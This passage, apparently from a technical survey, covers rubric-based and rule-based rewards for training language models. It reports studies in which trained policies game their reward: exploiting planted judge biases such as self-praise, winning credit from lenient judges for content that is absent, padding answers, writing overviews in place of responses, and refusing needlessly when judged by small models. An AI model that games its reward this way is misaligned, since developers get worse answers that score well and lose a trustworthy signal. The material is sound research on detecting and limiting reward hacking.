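Grouping still ranks the answer that misses the Essential criterion above the one that meets only that criterion, because the second answer hasn't completed either group. A weak prerequisite also leaves them in the wrong order. The gate gives the clearest protection, but it scores an answer that narrowly misses the Essential criterion at zero, the same as one that is wrong about everything.

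### Stated weight and effective weight

So far the examples have mostly assumed clear verdicts. Many judges return probabilities or other graded scores, and the weight in the rubric is then only part of what determines a criterion's influence. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's gain as the difference between its average score on answers that truly meet it and on those that don't:

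$$\Delta_i=\mathbb{E}[s_i\mid\text{met}]-\mathbb{E}[s_i\mid\text{not met}].$$

A criterion's effective weight is $w_i\Delta_i$, where $w_i$ is its stated weight and $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the judge's average scores when the criterion is met and when it isn't. Suppose an Essential criterion with weight 1.0 requires that the advice suit the patient, and the judge's scores average 0.6 when it does and 0.4 when it doesn't. An Optional criterion with weight 0.3 requires a bulleted list, and the averages are 0.95 and 0.05. The effective weights are $1.0\times0.2=0.20$ for suitability and $0.3\times0.9=0.27$ for formatting, so formatting counts more. So vague but important criteria can count for less than trivial ones that are easy to check.

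Equal weights therefore don't guarantee equal influence. Yes/no verdicts don't solve the problem, because a judge makes more mistakes on some criteria than on others. Rescaling the scores to give every criterion the same gain made the rankings worse when Fan and colleagues tried it using the true labels, with Mistral-7B as the judge. The share of answer sets in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Dividing a criterion's scores by a small gain also magnifies the judge's random errors on that criterion.

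Their own method limits extreme scores instead. It finds a typical low score and a typical high score within each set of answers and moves any score outside this range to the nearest end, so one very confident verdict can't outweigh several moderate ones. This raised the first figure from 75.3% to 77.2%. In training, it raised a policy's WritingBench score from 43.3 to 52.2, compared with 45.8 when the scores weren't limited.

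Fan and colleagues define the better answer as the one that meets more criteria, so meeting any criterion can make up for missing any other. These rankings therefore can't show whether an important criterion gets enough influence. The definition also weakens their finding that the benchmark's official importance weights are unreliable. Those weights improved the rankings in four of ten settings, worsened them in four and made no difference in two, but they had little chance to help because the definition ignores importance.

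### How rule-based rewards compare

OpenAI's rule-based rewards are also a weighted sum, but two parts of the design should limit how much one criterion can make up for another. This is an inference from how the method works, and Mu and colleagues don't report it as a result.

Class features multiply probabilities, so they act like a soft version of ProRubric's groups. A polite tone can't make an answer "ideal" if the judge is nearly sure that the answer contains disallowed content. The product reward for GPT-5's safety training goes further, since an answer that gets no credit for safety gets no reward for being helpful.

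Fitting the weights is another safeguard because it corrects, as far as it can, cases in the fitting data where minor virtues or a high reward-model score make a harmful answer score higher than a refusal. The fit also uses the judge's actual scores, so it can give a larger weight to a proposition with a small gain. Fan and colleagues tested a similar approach that used a hinge loss to learn weights from labelled rankings, and it improved the rankings in nine of ten settings.

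Both safeguards have limits. Each proposition still adds to the reward separately, as does the reward model's score, which has no fixed maximum. The fit also uses only four generated answers per prompt. The low error rates that Mu and colleagues report on held-out answers cover only comparisons with the ideal answer, so they don't measure how often a harmful answer outranks a clumsy refusal.

In the earlier invented example, the fitted weights gave a refusal a total of 2.0 and took 1.5 points off a harmful answer. Suppose the policy produces a more polished harmful answer during training, and the reward model scores it at 4.0. Its total is 2.5, so it scores higher than the refusal even though the judge correctly marked it as disallowed. Developers could add such answers to the fitting data and refit the weights in minutes, but they would have to notice them first.

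## How scores and answer quality come apart during training

Developers need a second measure of answer quality to notice that a policy is exploiting its reward. Ordinary training rarely has a good one, because developers would already be using a reliable measure that was easy to run as the reward. Researchers have therefore run experiments that score answers with both the training reward and a slower or stronger measure, and track both scores as training continues.

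The gap between the two depends on optimisation pressure, which is how hard training pushes the policy towards high-scoring answers. More training steps increase it, and a KL penalty reduces it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as

$$J(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+B(y)+\epsilon,$$

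where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the answer, $B$ is what the judge adds for features that shouldn't count, and $\epsilon$ is noise. Reward hacking is then a stretch of training in which the average of $B$ rises while the average of $r_{\text{true}}$ stays flat or falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "overoptimization" for the harsher case, in which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true one.

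### Reward models under pressure

The standard measurements of how reward scores diverge from answer quality come from OpenAI and predate rubric training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) couldn't afford enough human ratings to follow a policy closely, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised a policy against each one, and scored the resulting answers with the large model.

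They applied pressure in two ways, with PPO and with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Either way, the large model's score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. They measured pressure by KL divergence, which is how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. If $d$ is the square root of that divergence, these curves fit the large model's score well:

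$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at the start, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the proxy's errors offset that improvement. Quality peaks where the slope is zero, at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-$n$ curve using data up to $n=1{,}000$, then found that it also fit data up to $n=60{,}000$.

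Larger proxy reward models, and those trained on more data, gave better results when policies were optimized against them. A larger policy didn't exploit the proxy more, since answer quality peaked at nearly the same KL distance from the starting policy for models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. Adding a KL penalty had an effect similar to stopping training early and didn't improve answer quality at a given distance, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

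Answer quality can fall as the proxy score rises only if the score's errors get worse among high-scoring answers or the policy can learn to exploit them. Random noise alone can't explain the fall. If the proxy score were true quality plus independent noise of equal variance, each extra point of score would still add half a point of true quality on average.

The problem also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve used for reinforcement learning to DPO-type methods, measuring quality by GPT-4-judged win rates. Correcting for answer length didn't eliminate the problem.

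### Wrong verdicts and missing criteria

Rubric scoring can fail in two ways. First, the judge may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet. In the bicarbonate example, it might accept "give bicarbonate cautiously" as a recommendation of 150 mEq. A better judge fixes this problem. Second, even when the judge is right about every criterion, the rubric may omit something important. The answer might give the right dose but add a harmful second drug that no criterion mentions.

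Wang and colleagues produced the first kind of failure on purpose. They scored each answer with an ordinary rubric judge and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge found a planted feature, such as self-praise. The bonus was large, since they counted an answer as successful if its clean score was above 0.5. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction following and on HealthBench, with four different features on each.

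In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the feature, and the training reward rose while the clean score stalled or fell. This began between steps 68 and 478. On instruction following, the policy exploited a bonus for particular words from step 116, one for a certain format from step 301 and one for self-praise from step 478. The order matched how often each feature accompanied good answers early in training. A feature that tends to occur in good answers gets reinforced along with them, so the policy learns to exploit the bonus sooner. This explanation seems plausible, although six runs are few to support a general rule.

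Training without a planted feature raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. Wang and colleagues suspect that two runs showed no hacking because the feature was too rare in that domain for the policy to produce it by chance. A judge can evidently have a serious flaw that does no harm until the policy produces an answer that triggers it.

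*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses tasks that a program can check exactly, which removes the remaining doubt about the "clean" score. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against deliberately damaged checkers. In every repeated run, training with one over-generous checker led to lower true reward than training on the exact reward, and the policy exploited a second generous checker even more.

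### The same rubrics with a weak and a strong judge

Researchers don't plant the errors in an ordinary judge, so they have to find them with better judges. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues did this at Scale AI in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their co-authors include Gunjal, who led the work on Rubrics as Rewards. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, 19,800 science prompts, each with its own weighted rubric. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that costs much more to run. Each judge was used with each set of prompts, and the four runs otherwise had the same settings.

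A panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. The panel took no part in training. Because the criteria, weights and formula are identical, any gap between the panel's score and the training reward comes from differences in their verdicts.

To measure how much of the policy's progress was false, the researchers compared checkpoints 25 steps apart on 300 test prompts. For each criterion $c$ on each test prompt, let $n_c$ be 1 if the training judge credits it at the current checkpoint but didn't at the one before, and let $j_c$ be 1 if all three panel models reject it. Otherwise both are 0. With $w_c$ as the criterion's weight, the exploitation rate is

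$$E=\frac{\sum_c w_c\,n_c\,j_c}{\sum_c w_c\,n_c}.$$

Suppose a policy gains credit for three new criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the panel unanimously rejects only the first. The rate is 5/10, or 50%. If one panel model accepts that criterion, the rate drops to zero.

| Run | Judge's agreement with panel before training | Verdicts that wrongly gave credit | Exploitation rate during training |
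|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 82.9% | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, weak judge | 75.8% | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Science, strong judge | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak-judge runs, roughly two-thirds or more of the newly credited rubric weight was for things the panel agreed were missing from the answers. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in medicine, where this share started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

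The rates count a criterion only when its verdict changes, and doubtful verdicts change most easily. This is probably why the weak medical run starts at 39% even though only 10% of the judge's verdicts wrongly gave credit. The rate would also rise if the policy ran out of real improvements, even if it learned no new way to fool the judge.

The decline looks less dramatic in the scores. In the weak medical run, the panel's score rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250 and slipped to 0.360 by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. On HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, the same policy rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277. (The paper describes this as losing a quarter of the gain, but its own scores give 19%.) With the strong judge, the policy reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316. By these rubrics, the second half of training with the weak judge brought no further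 improvement and lost some of the earlier gain, but the policy still finished well ahead of where it started.

Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the judges with medical and science experts on a separate set of answers. The panel models had F1 scores, averaged over pass and fail verdicts, of 79.4 to 81.3. The strong judge scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and the weak judge scored 76.3 and 74.5. The strong judge agreed with experts about as well as the panel did, so some of the 15–28% counted as wrongly credited by the strong judge may be the panel's mistakes. The researchers call their rates lower bounds because they count a credit as wrong only when the whole panel rejects it, but that holds only if the panel is right when it's unanimous. Even with one training run per setup, the contrast between the weak and strong judges is much more reliable than any single rate.

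### What the judges got wrong

The researchers had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, then sorted the explanations into three groups. The examples here are invented and apply these groups to the bicarbonate rubric.

| Judge's error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Credits a criterion with several parts when the answer meets only some | 36.0% | The answer calculates 780 mEq but never gives the lower first dose |
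| Credits something the answer only implies | 34.6% | The answer recommends a small dose without explaining why, and the judge fills in the reason |
| Accepts a related or vaguer statement | 29.4% | "Give bicarbonate cautiously" passes as 150 mEq over four hours |

Criteria that joined two requirements caused 32.9% of all the errors, even though the judge's instructions said to pass a criterion only if every part was met. This supports the checklist method's preference for items that test one thing each. Splitting the joined criteria is the obvious thing to try, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether it reduces hacking.

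The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The researchers conclude that the errors reflect limits of rubric checking in general. That may be right, but one family of models described and sorted all the cases, which could make different judges' errors look more alike than they are.

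### A warning sign inside the policy

Calling three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked for a sign of stalled progress in the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, sampled ten answers $o$ to each prompt, and asked how likely the same policy would be to write those answers without seeing the rubric $C$. The self-internalization gap is the average difference per token:

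$$\Delta=\operatorname{mean}\big[\log\pi(o\mid x)-\log\pi(o\mid x,C)\big].$$

It is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same kind of answer without seeing the rubric as it would when shown it.

In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of the score's own peak. Under the weak judges, the training reward was still at or near its highest value at the last checkpoint, so it did not indicate when to stop. Across the three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's peak left the panel score at most 0.13 points below its best value on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping where the training reward was highest. The benefit is small in these runs, but the method adds little overhead and could matter more in a longer run.

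In the same measurements, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when its instructions included the medical rubric. Without the rubric, none of the compared medical checkpoints trained with the weak judge scored above 0.38. The untrained model could already satisfy most of the criteria when given them, so much of what it had to learn from training was which points to include.

The gap has a serious limitation because it measures progress towards the rubric. In the strong-judge runs, it kept improving until the end of training, even though the runs made the answers worse according to judges that didn't see the rubric. A developer relying on the gap would therefore have kept training.

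### Better rubric scores for worse answers

For this comparison, the panel models chose between answers from the untrained model and from the medical policy trained with the strong judge. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. (Leaving out ties and using majority votes gives 86.3% and 82.2%.) They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

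| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Training with a stronger judge reduced the fall in overall quality but did not eliminate it. In medicine, quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. (These figures differ slightly from the table, probably because they appear to use GPT-5.4's ratings alone.) Even in the best case, science with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons.

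Mahmoud and colleagues trace the problem to what the rubrics reward. They used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, held 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that require the judge to check for errors or unwanted content held only 8.6%. Training raised satisfaction of the first group from 27.6% to 42.5%, while satisfaction of the second fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Satisfaction of the criteria for safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to an answer, rose from 25.6% to 60.4%.

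The explanation is appealing because a rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain but not every way it might mislead or ramble. The earlier clinical result, in which coverage rose as appropriateness fell, looks similar, though it arose partly because the weighted sum let gains on some criteria offset losses on others.

However, the researchers say this part of their evidence is correlational. They didn't train a policy on rubrics with more penalties to test whether that would preserve answer quality. As answers to the same prompt met more of the presence criteria during training, they grew longer (a correlation of 0.53) and contained more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to the number of presence criteria met (−0.01). The answers seem to have contained more errors because they made more claims, not because each claim was less reliable.

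The judges' instructions based factual correctness on the number of false claims, so a long answer with five errors got the lowest mark even if nearly everything else in it was true. Judges also had to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer list with several mistakes. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it favours the untrained model, and no people compared the answers. The direction of the result is more trustworthy than the 78.4% figure, because all three judges separately preferred the untrained model on 68% to 73% of prompts.

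On HealthBench prompts, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. The researchers link this smaller fall to HealthBench's more balanced criteria, 22.5% of which, by weight, check for errors or unwanted content. But the policy was never trained on those criteria, and the judges who gave the overall ratings never saw them, so something else must explain the smaller fall, such as the prompts themselves.

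### Errors among the best answers

Zhang and colleagues offer an account in *Chasing the Tail* of which mistakes in a reward do the most harm. Their argument starts from the best possible result of training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The trained policy $\pi_r$ is the starting model $\pi_0$ with each answer's probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$. At $1/\beta=10$, this multiplier is about 148 times larger for an answer with reward 1.0 than for one with reward 0.5. Misjudging a poor answer hardly matters, because the policy will almost never write it.

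To make this precise, they rank the starting model's answers from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) by true quality, and let a function $f$ turn true quality into reward. They assume that $f$ only reshuffles the ranks. Write $k$ for $1/\beta$ and $q(u)$ for the true rank of the answer whose reward is $u$. The trained policy's chance of beating the starting model is then

$$W=\frac{k}{e^{k}-1}\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{ku}\,du.$$

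The KL divergence doesn't depend on $f$, so accurate and inaccurate rewards can be compared at the same divergence. The formula gives these win rates for a reward that orders all answers correctly, one that reverses the order of the better half, and one that reverses the order of the worse half.

| Pressure, $1/\beta$ | Correct reward | Better half reversed | Worse half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
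| 0 (no training) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 77% | 63% | 75% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| 50 | 98% | 52% | 98% |

Reversing the ranking of the worse half of answers has almost no effect on answer quality once optimization pressure is high. Reversing the ranking of the better half produces the same rise and fall in quality that Gao's team measured, because the policy first learns to avoid bad answers and then learns to prefer mediocre ones to excellent ones.

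The argument is sound if its assumptions hold, but it makes the strong assumption that reward depends only on true quality, so that two equally good answers always get equal reward. A judge that favors self-praise violates this, since it scores two equally good answers differently if only one of them boasts. The theory explains why it's important to rank good answers correctly, but it is little help in understanding tricks that raise scores at any level of quality.

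The remedy follows from it. GPT-4.1 writes a rubric from the prompt alone, then reads two strong answers and revises the rubric to tell them apart. In the full version, it repeats this several times, always with the two answers that score highest under the current rubric, from a pool written by 16 leading models. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on the finished rubrics, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. These are the results in medicine, where the win rate is against Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model:

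| How GPT-4.1 wrote the rubric | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| From the prompt only | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Revised with one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Revised with one pair of great answers | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Revised with four pairs of great answers | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Four pairs, from varied models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

In longer runs, policies trained on the original rubrics, or on rubrics revised with one pair, peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained on the fully revised rubrics also declined, but much later.

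GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the responses for the win rates. The researchers followed Gao's design in using one model for both roles, so that differences in preference between rubric writer and judge couldn't distort the comparison. The win rates therefore measure how well a rubric captures GPT-4.1's preferences. The HealthBench gains are better evidence of real improvement because experts wrote those criteria.

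A separate check partly supports the theory. Revising the rubrics with varied pairs of answers raised their agreement with GPT-4.1 from 40.3% to 47.9% when tested on pairs from the stronger model. (Ties counted as wrong, so 40.3% isn't worse than guessing.) But rubrics revised with less varied pairs agreed slightly more often, at 49.2%, and training with them still produced a slightly worse policy, so accuracy among good answers can't be all that matters.

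Rubrics clearly outperformed a conventional reward model only after several revisions. The reward model, trained on GPT-4.1's preferences between the policy's own answers, reached a 26.8% win rate and 0.304 on HealthBench. The unrevised rubrics had a lower win rate and about the same HealthBench score, so these results don't show that rubrics in general resist hacking better than reward models.

The remedy may also aggravate the problem that Mahmoud and colleagues found. In one example, two answers correctly diagnose a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes and tie at 18 out of 20 under the original rubric. The revised rubric separates them, 25 to 22 out of 27, mainly by requiring a mention of urgent imaging, which is medically useful but also one more thing to include. The most common kind of revision, at 16.7%, was to demand explicit statements or justifications, while new penalties made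 up 6.6%. Because GPT-4.1 was told to ignore length when choosing winners, the experiment would easily miss a policy that was becoming long-winded.

### Judge size in rule-based rewards

The closest evidence for rule-based rewards comes from changing the size of the judge. Mu and colleagues measured how often judges of four sizes agreed with the human labels on 518 answers. They then fitted the reward with each judge and counted how often that reward ranked a flawed answer above the ideal one.

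| Judge | Agreement with labels | Ranking errors, hard refusal | Ranking errors, soft refusal | Ranking errors, comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 43.8% | 5.2% | 23.2% | 32.7% |
| Small | 68.1% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 17.3% |
| Medium | 74.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| Large | 93.6% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

A judge with 43.8% agreement on yes/no questions could still rank hard refusals correctly 95% of the time. On whether an answer contains disallowed content, the extra-small judge was right 7.4% of the time and the small one 92.5%. These add up to almost 100%, as they would if one judge said "yes" to nearly everything and the other "no". Such a judge may still be useful because the reward uses its probabilities for "yes" and "no", which can differ between answers even when the word doesn't. Fitting can also give a misleading proposition a negative weight. Fitted weights may therefore offer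 some protection against a poor judge, at least on the kind of generated answers used for fitting.

Changing the judge's size had little effect on the safety of a medium-sized policy, but smaller judges led to more unnecessary refusals. This fits their high error rates on prompts that call for compliance. The style of hard refusals was good with the smallest judge, worse with the middle sizes, and good again with the largest. Mu and colleagues suggest that the policy trained with the smallest judge mostly learned to refuse, and learned to do it well, while those trained with middle-sized judges learned to refuse less often but didn't learn the right style.

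The judges' accuracy figures suggest another possible cause. An ideal hard refusal must add nothing beyond the refusal, and accuracy on that proposition followed the same pattern, at 91.7%, 8.2%, 10.1% and 88.8% from the smallest judge to the largest. This explanation is a guess, because the smallest judge may have scored well only by always giving the same answer. It would be easy to test by replacing the verdicts on that proposition alone.

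All these scores come from the end of training, so they don't show how hacking changed over time or whether a policy was better halfway through.

### Checklists and the overview trick

In initial experiments for *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, policies sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response. An overview can touch on every checklist item, so a lenient judge could give it a high score. Viswanathan's team don't say how often this happened.

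In response, they added the universal criterion, the fixed item about directness and tone that also penalises excessive or off-topic material. It has the maximum importance, 100, but its share of the total weight falls as the list gets longer. It has 28% of the weight next to three items with importance 100, 90 and 70, and 15% next to seven items with importance 80 each. It also combines two demands in one item, the form that most often misled the judges at Scale AI.

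DPO limits how far this kind of hacking can go. The judge scores pairs of answers from the starting model before training begins, so the policy can't be rewarded for new exploits it develops during training. Overviews still appeared, presumably because some of the starting model's answers already looked like overviews and scored well. The paper reports benchmark results only for finished models, so it doesn't show how quality changed during training.

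### Why these results can't rank the methods

The 65% exploitation rate for a weak rubric judge and the 97.1 F1 score for rule-based rewards come from very different experiments, so comparing them can't establish that fixed rules are safer.

| Method | Task | Algorithm | How researchers checked quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based rewards | Refusing or complying | PPO | Five late checkpoints, plus human grading of final models |
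| Rubrics with weak and strong judges | Medicine and science | GRPO | A panel every 25 steps |
| Rubrics revised with strong answers | General, medicine and finance | GRPO | Win rates and benchmarks during longer runs |
| Checklists | Everyday instructions | DPO | Benchmarks after training |

A policy has little room to pad refusals, which are short and nearly uniform, but it can always add another point to a medical answer. The rubric studies also found more hacking partly because they checked for it at regular intervals. Liu's team did not train a policy on DeepSeek-GRM's scores, so their results can't show how well its principles hold up under optimization.

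The closest comparison between fixed and prompt-specific criteria is the checklist experiment in which the same judge scored answers on four general qualities. It shows which criteria trained the better model after two passes through the data, but not which would have failed first under stronger optimization.

A method that looks robust after a short run could easily look different after a longer one, because the policy may not yet have started exploiting a weakness in the judge. The main Rubrics as Rewards runs lasted 300 steps, while the policy in Wang's experiment didn't begin to exploit the self-praise bonus on instruction following until step 478, although steps aren't equivalent across experiments.

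## Changing criteria and weights while training runs

A rubric written before training becomes less useful as the policy changes, because a criterion the policy reliably meets no longer separates its better answers from its worse ones. In the *Focal Reward* experiments, an untrained 7-billion-parameter model averaged 9.37 out of 10 on the easy criteria and 3.24 on the hard ones. Training with fixed weights raised these averages to 9.51 and 5.24. The easy criteria kept their full weight throughout, although the model had almost no room to improve on them.

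The policy also starts to fail, and sometimes to improve, in ways that no criterion mentions. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric awards 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One answer adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and another adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid. Both get full marks, so training can't favour the first.

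### Adding criteria by comparing answers

Rezaei's team at Scale AI add new criteria at every training step. For each prompt, the current policy generates eight answers, and a control model, which is either the model from before training began or the policy from the previous step, generates eight more. OpenAI's o3-mini then compares the answers in pairs, one from each source. It lists differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover and turns the useful ones into weighted criteria. After it merges duplicates, about eight new criteria remain. The judge scores the policy's answers on both the original and new criteria, and GRPO updates the policy. In the published algorithm, the list of new criteria starts empty each time a prompt comes up.

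The researchers justify this with a bound on the error in each update. Let $g_U$ be the update direction under a complete rubric, $g_R$ the direction under the rubric in use, and $I$ the set of missing criteria. Then

$$\lVert g_U-g_R\rVert\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\rVert^2}\;\sum_{i\in I}|w_i|.$$

Each missing criterion that the method finds lowers the limit on the right, provided that the criterion belongs in the complete rubric and has the correct weight. In the limewater example, however, a criterion based on the "better" answer would reward a false claim, because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky.

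The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general prompts and, separately, on 1,864 science and maths problems, all with human-written rubrics. The AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard columns give win rates, and the "adjusted" column corrects for answer length.

| Criteria used in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
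| Human-written rubric | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Plus fixed general requirements | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
| Plus criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| Plus criteria from pairs, untrained control | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 |
| Plus criteria from pairs, previous policy as control | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

Criteria from pairs beat the fixed rubric on all four measures. The largest gain, 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, falls to 2.4 points after correcting for length, so longer answers probably account for much of it. The fixed general requirements borrowed from the checklist method also helped less on all four measures than criteria from pairs did.

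Some of the new criteria, such as "The response avoids over-specification and over-enumeration", target padding. However, these experiments test only whether the finished policy is better and don't check whether it exploits the judge less.

### Vacuous credit and MetaRubric's weights

New criteria don't help if the judge gives credit for things that aren't in the answer, which *MetaRubric* calls "vacuous credit". In its example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, and whether this depends on the region. One criterion requires asking where the patient lives. The answer only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

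To measure the problem, the researchers took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion during training. When GPT-5.5 deleted everything that could satisfy the criterion but left the generic statements, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted the generic statements and kept the required content, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. The required content therefore made surprisingly little difference to the verdict, though some answers may not have deserved their original credit and so had little relevant content to delete.

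One such error can reverse what the policy learns. Suppose three answers should score 0.5 and a fourth should score 0.4. If the judge wrongly adds 0.2 to the fourth, its score moves from below the group's average to above it, and GRPO makes that answer more likely instead of less likely.

*MetaRubric* has the judge give three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. An answer that gives the wrong sample size therefore fails the criterion, even though it contains the required kind of content.

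Training then alternates between updating the policy and updating the rubric. Each criterion has one of four severity levels, with base weights $\omega_h$ of 4 for nice-to-have, 5 for should-have, 6 for must-have and 8 for contraindication, which marks something the answer must avoid. The weight of criterion $k$ is

$$w_k=\omega_h\exp(\tau_g),$$

where $\tau_g$ is an adjustment shared by a group of similar criteria and starts at zero. At the end of each stage, the judge model grades up to 96 recent answers in a separate pass. If $L_g$ is the group's failure rate and $\bar L$ the average over groups, the update is

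$$\tau_g\leftarrow\tau_g+0.1\,(L_g-\bar L).$$

Groups that the policy fails more often than average therefore gain weight. The adjustments must average zero, and none can change a weight by more than a factor of 1.2, the smallest ratio between neighbouring severity levels.

A language model also proposes clearer wording, such as changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". With the new wording, the judge must agree more closely with reference verdicts on 20 held-out cases, and a reviewer must confirm that the requirement hasn't changed. GPT-5.4-mini serves as judge, proposer, reviewer and source of the reference verdicts, so these checks would miss an error that it makes in all four roles.

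With Qwen3-4B as the policy, adapting the rubric during training gave 78.4% accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions, compared with 72.4% for ordinary GRPO. On HealthBench-Hard, the hardest HealthBench conversations, the accuracy score was 13.0, compared with 10.6 for ordinary GRPO. But Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, scored 13.3 on HealthBench-Hard without adapting the rubric. Each result comes from a single run, so these small differences are uncertain.

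Freezing the rubric's weights and wording while keeping the evidence checks lowered the HealthBench-Hard score by 3.2 points, to slightly below ordinary GRPO. The adaptation therefore seems to matter more than the stricter judging. A new policy trained with the final rubric from the start scored only 9.0. The researchers suggest that the sequence of changes matters because each rubric suits the policy's errors at that point in training.

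### Scoring a random part of the rubric

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the criteria and weights fixed but score only a random subset of the criteria at each step. They first measured what happens without dropout. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical and science prompts in separate runs, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on held-out prompts and rubrics from HealthBench-Hard or ResearchQA. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, graded the same answers.

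On HealthBench-Hard, Claude's score rose to 31.2% by about step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. On ResearchQA, Claude's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. Late in training, the policies earned 98% and 95% of the available reward on their training prompts, so they had almost nothing left to learn from the rubrics. By then, every science answer reached the length limit, and most were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

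Dropout leaves roughly 30% or 50% of the criteria out of the reward but always keeps at least three. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same subset, which keeps their scores comparable, and the next step uses a new subset. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion therefore earns a reward only some of the time.

The effect on training is mainly noise. Let $\delta_i$ be how far an answer's score on criterion $i$ is above the group's average. If training drops each criterion independently with probability $f$, the answer's total lead has, before GRPO rescales it,

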